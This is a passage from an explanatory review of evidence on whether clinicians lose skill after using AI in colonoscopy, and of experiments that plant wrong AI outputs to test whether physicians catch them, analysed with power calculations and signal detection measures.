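The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen male endoscopists fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. In both comparisons, the groups that started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why Centre 3 fell more than Centre 2. It can't easily explain the overall fall across the four centres, unless their combined results that autumn happened to be exceptionally good.

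### What else changed that winter

All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, so any other change in Polish endoscopy that winter would look like an effect of the AI. At least one large change occurred on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

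Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), argues that this jump in workload could have tired or hurried the endoscopists. The objection is reasonable, but the figures probably overstate the increase in total workload, perhaps by a lot. They cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the additional ones replaced screening procedures that the centres had stopped doing. The suspension of screening may matter more because it changed which patients were examined.

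Patients seen after the AI arrived were slightly younger (a median of 59 years, down from 62), and more of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%). Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these changes have opposite effects on the number of adenomas to find. Adjusting for the recorded differences changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. Zhou's concern is about differences that nobody recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before the AI arrived and 40% after, and adjustment cannot correct for differences in these unrecorded reasons.

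*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), drawing on a published critique by Ahmad, argues that the secondary outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and both this count and the adenoma detection rate dropped by about a fifth. The count varies more from patient to patient, so a similar proportional fall did not reach significance (p = 0.071).

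Advanced adenomas are better evidence for the critics, because the number found stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about half. Advanced adenomas are also usually larger than other adenomas, and an endoscopist whose attention had slipped would probably miss small ones first.

Budzyń and colleagues chose three-month periods so that the endoscopists' skills would have little time to change for other reasons, and they argue that people this experienced rarely change quickly. For the same reason, Osmani questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months or had only changed habits. The study can't settle this, partly because the records did not include withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope.

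In reply to letters about the study in the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed trials with proper control conditions. That assessment seems right. The fall is too large and too consistent across centres to dismiss as noise, but a before-and-after comparison in one unusual winter can't show that the AI caused it.

### A Norwegian study that took the AI away

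Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their measurements in advance. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six were experienced, with more than 1,000. The study ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 procedures.

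The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this figure because it doesn't require a pathology report. However, it depends on the endoscopist's estimate of size and leaves out the tiny polyps that the software is best at finding.

| Endoscopists | Phase 1, before AI | Phase 2, with AI | Phase 3, AI removed |
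|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, with odds ratios of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the inexperienced endoscopists and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

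The inexperienced group's detection rate was 31.9% in phase 1 and 36.3% in phase 3. Most of this difference, which amounts to more than half of the group's earlier gain, comes from a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven endoscopists did only 17, 25 and 14 procedures in phase 3, and two of them had been among the group's lowest detectors from the start. Together the three did 44% of the group's procedures in phase 1 but only 12% in phase 3. Weighting each endoscopist's phase 3 rate by their share of phase 1 procedures gives a group rate of about 30%, slightly below the phase 1 rate. The patients changed too, with fewer having inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which these endoscopists found fewer polyps. The statistical model adjusts for both changes, which is why its odds ratio is close to 1.

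The fixed order of the phases is a bigger problem. Inexperienced endoscopists had an average of about 17 months between phase 1 and phase 3, and may well have been improving anyway at that stage of their careers. If they would have gained 5 points from practice alone and lost 5 to the AI, the study would have shown no change. Pedersen and colleagues included time in their analysis and found no significant effect, but time and phase were so closely correlated that a model can hardly separate them. A comparison group that never had the AI would have shown how much improvement to expect. The problem is smaller for experienced endoscopists, who had about ten months between the phases and less left to learn.

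The experienced group is also the better comparison with Poland, and its confidence interval matters more here than the lack of a significant change. The interval runs from an odds ratio of 0.76 to 1.12, which from a starting rate of 28.3% means anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The result is therefore compatible with a loss of 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two estimates, 0.69 for Poland and 0.93 for Norway, are about 1.8 standard errors apart, slightly below the usual threshold for a significant difference. Norway's result makes a large and lasting loss less likely, but it conflicts with Poland's less than the two conclusions suggest.

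Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results. The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the loss wears off once the AI is gone, it would appear in Poland and fade in Norway. The Norwegian data could test this, because the effect should be strongest in each endoscopist's first few procedures after removal, although an average over all of phase 3 would hide a decline that lasted a week.

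Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the software, so they had little to lose when it was withdrawn. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it.

### How many procedures, and how many endoscopists

A study that finds no change is informative only if it was large enough to find one. For two phases with detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of procedures needed in each phase, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, is roughly

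$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a change from 30% to 35%, the target Pedersen and colleagues set, requires about 1,370 procedures per phase by this formula. They calculated 688 per phase for each experience group. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 1,376, which is twice 688, so they seem to have split one sample between the two groups. The 87% power they report for their enlarged sample of 5,000 is also correct only if the groups are pooled.

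But the study's main outcomes were changes within each group. With 688 procedures per phase, the chance of detecting a true 5-point change within a group is only about 51%. With the number of procedures actually completed in phases 1 and 3, the chance was about 69% for the experienced endoscopists and 43% for the inexperienced ones, so a real 5-point change in the inexperienced group would probably have gone undetected.

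The number of procedures needed depends heavily on the size of the fall to be detected. A study needs about 820 procedures per phase to detect a fall in adenoma detection rate as large as the one in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It needs about 8,000 per phase to detect a fall from 30% to 28%.

The formula also treats every procedure as independent, which flatters a study with few endoscopists. Some people may lose skill when the AI goes and others may not. In Norway three of the experienced endoscopists finished lower than they started and three finished higher. Let $J$ be the number of endoscopists, $m$ the number of procedures each does per phase, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their true changes. The squared standard error of the average change is then

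$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{Jm}.$$

More procedures per person shrink the second term but leave the first alone. With an invented $\sigma$ of 5 points and rates of about 30% and 35%, the margin of error for different designs would be:

| Invented example | Procedures per phase | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 13 endoscopists, 100 procedures each | 1,300 | ±4.5 |
| 13 endoscopists, 1,000 procedures each | 13,000 | ±2.9 |
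| 50 endoscopists, 100 procedures each | 5,000 | ±2.3 |

A hospital group that wants to learn about endoscopists in general should therefore recruit more of them before asking each one for more procedures. A single hospital that only wants to know about its own staff can ignore the first term.

### Improvement in Japan and among Polish trainees

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. After matching patients on their characteristics, the researchers compared 2,356 procedures with the AI and 2,356 without. There were 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

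The researchers divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose adenoma detection rate before the AI was at least 25%, and low detectors. They plotted cumulative sums, which are running totals that rise when someone finds adenomas more often than expected and fall when they find them less often. Both groups improved with the AI. High detectors also improved without it, while low detectors showed no significant change.

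This result counts against the idea that using AI on some days weakens performance on the others. The Japanese endoscopists, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without the AI over the same period, but they did so for much longer. However, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, people can improve for many other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes the result but acknowledges that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on its research team.

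The Japanese data also raise a doubt about the detection rate as a measure. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noticed that endoscopists had found more invasive cancers in the group without AI. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would hardly need software to see them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but such a difference could also affect their main result. And if endoscopists can raise their detection rate by finding more tiny adenomas, a steady rate without AI no longer guarantees that they are inspecting the bowel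 as carefully as before.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new endoscopists in Poland who had trained with AI from the start and three who had trained without it, using each person's first 1,000 unaided procedures after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%).

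Unlike the others, this study includes a group that learned without the AI, and its result is the opposite of never-skilling. But each group had only three people. The reported confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points treats the 6,000 procedures as independent, even though endoscopists differ a great deal from one another. Among the inexperienced Norwegians, rates before any AI ranged from 22% to 46%. If the Polish trainees varied as much, two groups of three would often differ by 5 points or more even with identical training.

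Orzeszko and colleagues also report that the AI-trained group spent longer inspecting the bowel (9 minutes versus 8), although the time was missing for 38% of procedures. They suspect that frequent alerts during training taught these endoscopists to look more thoroughly. If so, the AI had improved a habit that continued after the alerts stopped.

### Evidence from other fields

Sánchez found only one study of skill retention, by Budzyń and colleagues. The Japanese, Norwegian and trainee studies add to that count, but they all concern colonoscopy too. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, and that the concern rests on theory and on studies of other kinds of imaging. In radiology and pathology, comparable measurements of physicians who routinely use AI and then work without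 it are hard to find. Colonoscopy results can't substitute for those measurements, because spotting a growth on a moving image has little in common with choosing between three diagnoses.

A study from Kenya shows a way to look for learning without taking the tool away. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a program built on a large language model, at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The program checks the patient's record in the background each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medications. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red for a serious warning the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

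Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic, in a study of 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Those figures measure how clinicians performed with the AI's help. The evidence about learning comes from the tool's first output in each visit, before the clinician can correct the problem it flags. In the group with the tool, the share of visits where this first output was a red flag fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes before the AI pointed them out.

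The idea is useful because it needs no AI-off days and uses data that the software already records. A hospital could follow the same number for years. Penda also had a comparison group, because it ran the program silently for the other half of the clinicians and stored the flags they would have seen. This comparison is essential because Penda adjusted the flag thresholds during the first month to avoid annoying people with false alarms, and a more lenient program would produce fewer red flags even if nobody had learned anything. In that case, the stored flags in the comparison group would fall too.

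Other explanations are harder to exclude. Penda also coached the clinicians, showed them how they ranked against their colleagues on unresolved red flags, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well, any of which could have changed their work. The AI's red flags are also the measure of the clinicians' performance. A missing temperature or blood pressure reading sets off a flag, so a clinician who learns to always enter vital signs will see fewer flags without reasoning any better about the diagnosis. Independent reviewers could check this by scoring the clinicians' first entries, saved before any flag appeared.

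Even a real improvement in first entries would not be enough to show that clinicians reason better unaided. These clinicians knew that a check was coming, and some may have taken more care because of it. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts for a few weeks while still recording them. If the rate of initial red flags stayed near 35%, the clinicians would have learned something that lasted, but if it went back to 45%, the alerts had mainly kept them careful.

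### Lost skill or lower effort

The Polish endoscopists, too, may have found fewer adenomas because they had become worse at recognising them or because they looked less hard. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suppose that people who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, and a mammography experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. This explanation would also fit the three-month time span, because an expectation can change behaviour at once, long before skills have had time to decay.

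In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov give a more concrete version of the worry, that endoscopists may begin to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign possibility, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps on the screen may pay more attention to bringing every fold of the bowel into view, which may be a good trade while the software is on. The Polish figures give this little support, since detection with the AI was no better than it had been before the AI was introduced.

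Experiments outside medicine have found signs of both reduced effort and missing knowledge. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had lost their AI help skipped more problems, which suggests they were less willing to try. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which people randomly given AI access showed less mastery of a code library that was new to them. Trying harder when tested would not have closed that gap, because they had never learned the material.

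For colonoscopy, some of the data that would distinguish lower effort from lost skill are easy to collect. The simplest is withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist takes to withdraw the scope while examining the colon. If endoscopists find less on days without AI and also spend less time looking, lower effort is the likelier cause. The time should exclude minutes spent removing polyps, because an endoscopist who finds fewer of them will finish sooner anyway.

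Video can help explain why an endoscopist is finding a smaller share of adenomas. The share found is $e \times r$, where $e$ is the share of a patient's adenomas that the camera shows and $r$ is the share of those that the endoscopist recognises. In an invented example, an endoscopist begins with $e = 0.80$ and $r = 0.75$ and finds 60% of adenomas, but later finds 48%. The cause could be hurried inspection, with $e$ down to 0.64, or poorer recognition, with $r$ down to 0.60. Researchers could record AI-off procedures and run the software on the video afterwards. Growths that the software marked but the endoscopist missed would lower the estimate of $r$, once experts had confirmed them from the recording. Estimating $e$ is harder, because nobody knows how many adenomas stayed out of view, but reviewers can score how much of the lining the camera showed.

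A low $r$ can reflect either lost skill or inattention, since a distracted expert also overlooks what is on the screen. To tell the two apart, researchers could test endoscopists on a fixed set of video clips before deployment and on an equally difficult set a few months later, both under exam conditions, where most people try hard. An endoscopist who does as well on the second set as on the first, but worse with patients, has probably kept the skill but stopped using it fully.

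| Measured without AI, after months of use | If effort has fallen | If skill has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent inspecting the bowel | Shorter | About the same |
| Share of the lining shown on camera | Lower | About the same, unless camera handling has worsened |
| Score on video clips under exam conditions | About the same | Lower |
| Detection after a reminder to search without relying on the AI | Recovers at once | Recovers slowly, with practice |

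The reminder could be tested in its own randomised trial. On a random half of the AI-off days, endoscopists would receive a message before their first procedure that the AI is off, along with their recent detection rate. Detecting a 6-percentage-point difference in that rate would require about 1,640 procedures, 820 with the message and 820 without, which is roughly two and a half times the 648 unaided procedures in the second Polish period.

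Whether an endoscopist misses an adenoma through lost skill or reduced effort makes no difference to the patient, but it would change how a hospital responds. Reminders and regular feedback may be enough to restore effort, while lost skill needs practice. Both letters recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. These would give endoscopists practice, but someone who merely relaxes when the AI is off might relax during those periods too.

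## Testing whether clinicians notice wrong or conflicting advice

Withdrawing the AI shows how clinicians perform alone, but on most days they have the AI, and the risk is that they will accept a wrong output. Real errors are hard to study because a good tool makes few of them and someone has to confirm each one. Researchers instead plant errors among correct outputs and count how many the clinicians catch. In most of these experiments, clinicians missed a large share. The count alone doesn't show whether clinicians can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, because a clinician who distrusts every output will also catch nearly all the errors.

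### How to plant an error

A seeded error is a wrong AI output that researchers deliberately mix in with correct ones. They start with cases whose right answer they can establish without the AI, for example from a biopsy, years of follow-up or a panel of specialists. Each case must also contain evidence against the wrong output, because even a vigilant clinician could accept a false diagnosis that nothing in the chart contradicts.

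The wrong advice should match the tool's correct advice in format, length and confidence. Errors the tool has actually made are the best source, because invented ones can be too obvious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) planted extreme underdoses and overdoses in advice on treating sepsis. They acknowledge that using such extreme doses may overstate how often physicians would stop an unsafe recommendation.

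An AI can also be wrong by missing a finding, and a test that plants only false findings would not show whether clinicians catch such omissions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Written answers can be wrong in more ways. Ashoo separates three checks that a physician has to make: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and fits the patient. Researchers could plant errors that test each check. A physician can expose a false citation in a minute, but a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate citations is much harder to catch. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on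 whether physicians catch such conclusions.

Ideally, researchers prepare both a correct and a wrong AI output for each case and randomly assign which one each clinician sees. Otherwise, the wrong outputs may happen to be on the hardest cases. Researchers also tend to show correct outputs first, so that participants have some reason to trust the tool before it fails.

Evaluators need to record what clinicians do as well as what they think. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which residents classified breast images and chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, some residents still classified the image correctly, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Scoring only the classification would have missed these changes.

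### Telling good judgment from general suspicion

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task. Here the signal is a wrong output. A hit is a wrong output that the clinician flags, and a false alarm is a correct output that the clinician flags. The theory supposes that every output gives the clinician some impression of being wrong, usually a stronger one when it really is wrong, and that the clinician flags any output whose impression passes a personal threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

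$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the clinician tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and it is zero for someone who flags both at the same rate. The criterion, $c$, measures reluctance to flag. It is positive for a clinician who needs strong grounds to flag an output and negative for one who flags readily.

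Suppose two physicians each review 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| Invented example | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Reed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Dr Shah | 17 of 20 (85%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 1.42 | −0.33 |

Dr Shah is no better than Dr Reed at recognising errors but catches more of them by being more suspicious of all outputs. A hospital that counted only catches would therefore prefer Shah. When errors are rare, this suspicion leads to many more queries about correct outputs for each extra error caught. If both physicians kept their current catch and query rates over 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, Reed would catch 12 errors and query 98 correct outputs, while Shah would catch 17 and query 343. At two minutes per query, Shah would need about eight extra hours to check correct outputs, and would catch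 five more errors. The extra time would be worthwhile if the errors were lethal drug doses, but probably not if they were misspelled street names.

Twenty errors are too few to rank the two on discrimination, because each $d'$ has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. The margin for $c$ is half as wide, so the difference in suspicion is clear. With three or four planted errors per person, as in several of the experiments below, $d'$ is meaningful only for a group. The formula also fails when someone flags all or none of the errors, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged cases and 1 to each total.

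### What clinicians have caught and missed

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the category. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

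Experience may offer better protection in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine brain scans, some with harmless features that the AI had marked as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings of these falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers in each experience group, this consistency could be due to the particular readers rather than their experience.

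Festor and colleagues used a more realistic setting, placing each of 38 physicians in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a chart, a vital signs monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The physician examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw the AI's recommendation. In two of the six scenarios, the recommendation was unsafe, for example a sharp increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physician then said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

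Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of about −0.2 for the group. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for a second opinion, but its figure for safe recommendations is still 29%, which excludes those requests. Physicians asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so the false-alarm rate that counts these requests must lie between 36% and 65%, and $d'$ between about 1.0 and 1.8. Asking for a second opinion raised the catch rate, but it may not have made the group better at telling unsafe recommendations from safe ones.

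Some of the 29% were probably not mistakes, because doctors don't agree on the correct dose for these patients. The participants' own prescriptions varied widely before they saw any advice, so a physician who stopped a "safe" recommendation may just prescribe differently.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians and gave a hint of how they caught the errors. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations versus 700), but they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or return more to the chart or the monitor. They seem to have rejected the dose because it was far from what they had in mind. That method works for extreme errors but would be much less useful for subtle ones.

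Physicians did much worse with written drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) that gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

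Those figures imply that roughly four to eight physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Counting edits would therefore overstate how many errors physicians notice. It would also measure false alarms poorly, because physicians rewrite accurate drafts to make them warmer or shorter.

In September 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a study of junior clinicians reading medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Ashoo reports that the clinicians caught 15.8% of the model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and the catch rate was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and the result may not hold for experienced physicians.

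How bad a catch rate of 15.8% is depends on how often the clinicians also flagged true statements. If they had flagged 1% of them, their $d'$ would have been about 1.3, not far below that of the intensive-care physicians. The main problem would then have been reluctance to object, and encouraging them to speak up would have helped. If they had flagged 15.8% of the true statements too, their $d'$ would have been zero, and encouragement would not have improved their ability to tell false statements from true ones.

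The intensive-care physicians may have done better because they faced gross errors in their own specialty, had no time limit, and had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. Committing first matters because physicians in another experiment, reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

### Automation bias or ordinary bad advice

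Qazi and colleagues planted errors in one group's AI recommendations, and their trial has become a standard citation for automation bias among trained physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the participants worked in Pakistan and had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could use ordinary reference sources and ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians given recommendations with planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

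The effect on the cases with wrong advice must have been larger than that, because half of the recommendations given to the misled group were sound. If physicians in that group did as well as the other group on the cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Not all of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who never saw the wrong advice.

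The trial shows that participants were still prone to error after 20 hours of AI training. Ashoo concludes from it that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial couldn't test this because everyone had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison.

The result may have little to do with AI. False information worsens physicians' decisions, and presumably would have done so if the same text had come from a consultant or a textbook. Sánchez cites some evidence for this view, an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was presented as coming from an AI or a human expert. But Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced the final decision significantly more than human advice did.

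A more basic gap is the lack of a group without AI. Without one, the difference between scores with right and wrong advice combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. If physicians scored 62% with wrong advice and 90% with right advice, and would have scored 75% without AI (an invented figure), then 15 of the 28 points are lost help and 13 are harm. If they would have scored 62% without AI, the wrong advice neither helped nor harmed them. Dratsch's mammography experiment has the same gap, since the radiologists always saw a suggestion.

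A conclusive trial would need four groups: no advice, correct advice, wrong advice labeled as AI, and the same wrong advice, identically worded, attributed to a senior colleague. Comparing no advice with wrong advice would measure the harm, and comparing the two labels would measure how much of it comes from deference to machines in particular. The trial would need far more physicians than the 22 per group in Qazi's trial. Detecting a difference between 62% and 72% takes about 340 decisions per group, or at least 115 physicians per group with three misleading cases each.

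The dispute is partly about what "automation bias" means. If it means trusting a machine more than a person, the human-advice group is essential, and Qazi's trial hasn't shown that bias. If it means accepting a machine's output despite good reasons to reject it, the group without advice matters more, because it shows whether physicians could have reached the right answer on their own. Other experiments already include that comparison, and they suggest the harm is real. The breast-screening readers did much worse when the AI flagged nothing than when they had no AI, and a large experiment on hospital clinicians found a smaller harm to treatment decisions.

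### Hiding the outputs that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians are poor at catching AI errors, a hospital could try to show them fewer. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe and suggest designs to support that vigilance. Developers favour a design called selective prediction, in which the software withholds outputs that are probably wrong and tells the clinician to decide alone.

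In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested selective prediction on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases, based on real records, of patients who were struggling to breathe. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, alone or in combination, and each had its own treatment. Clinicians worked without AI on the first three cases. For the other six, they were randomly assigned to see either all of the AI's predictions or a version that withheld the wrong ones with the message that the model "defers to you". To imitate an imperfect filter, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

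| On the predictions that the filter would hide | No AI | AI shown | AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% measures the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. Signal detection also applies here, with disease as the signal and treatment as the flag. Calculated from the group rates, $d'$ was about 0.75 without AI and 0.10 with the wrong predictions, so clinicians who saw those predictions hardly distinguished patients who needed a treatment from patients who did not. With the predictions withheld, $d'$ recovered only to about 0.43. These values are rough because the published rates have wide confidence intervals.

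Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that there is no pneumonia, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The causes that the AI did list may also have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

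The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected comparisons with them, but not the comparison between the two versions of the AI. Anyone planning an AI-off test can take the result as a warning that seeing an AI decline to answer is not the same as having no AI.

### Conflicts with guidelines, colleagues and other AI

In all of these experiments, the AI's advice conflicts mainly with the patient's own data (the image, the chart or the blood pressure). Clinicians also get advice that contradicts a guideline or a colleague, and increasingly advice from one AI that contradicts another. These conflicts need a different kind of test, because the clinician can see the disagreement and has to decide which source is right.

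A second part of the intensive-care simulation came closest to testing how physicians respond to a colleague. In one unsafe scenario per physician, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe recommendation they had first stopped. This measures whether physicians stand by their decision when a colleague sides with the AI. A test of the opposite conflict would have the nurse object to the AI's dose, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and count how often the physician listened.

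Physicians risk losing that kind of objection altogether. In *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) point out that a clinician who asks a chatbot in private no longer sees a colleague's raised eyebrow. They also expect clinicians to turn to AI for problems outside their expertise. A test that, like the intensive care one, uses only cases from the clinician's own specialty would leave those problems out.

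Scoring every departure from a guideline as an AI error would be a mistake, because a standard dose may be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, and the AI may have accounted for that. A fair test would include cases where the guideline is right and cases where the AI is right. Rejecting the AI's advice would count as a hit when the guideline is right and as a false alarm when the AI is right. A clinician who always followed the guideline would then have a 100% hit rate but also a 100% false alarm rate, showing no ability to distinguish good AI advice from bad.

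A test should include cases where two AI tools give the same wrong answer. These are more dangerous than cases where the tools disagree, because disagreement at least warns the clinician. Agreement may be weak evidence that the answer is right. Hunton and colleagues note that a note-writing tool and a consumer chatbot can come from the same family of models. A model can also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so researchers need to store the outputs in advance and show every participant the same ones.

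### Why a test with many errors flatters the clinician

The share of wrong outputs in these experiments is far higher than any hospital would tolerate, and people who repeatedly see errors start to look for them. The share was 4 in 18 for the patient messages, 12 in 40 for the mammograms, 2 in 6 in intensive care and 3 in 6 for the misled group in Qazi's trial.

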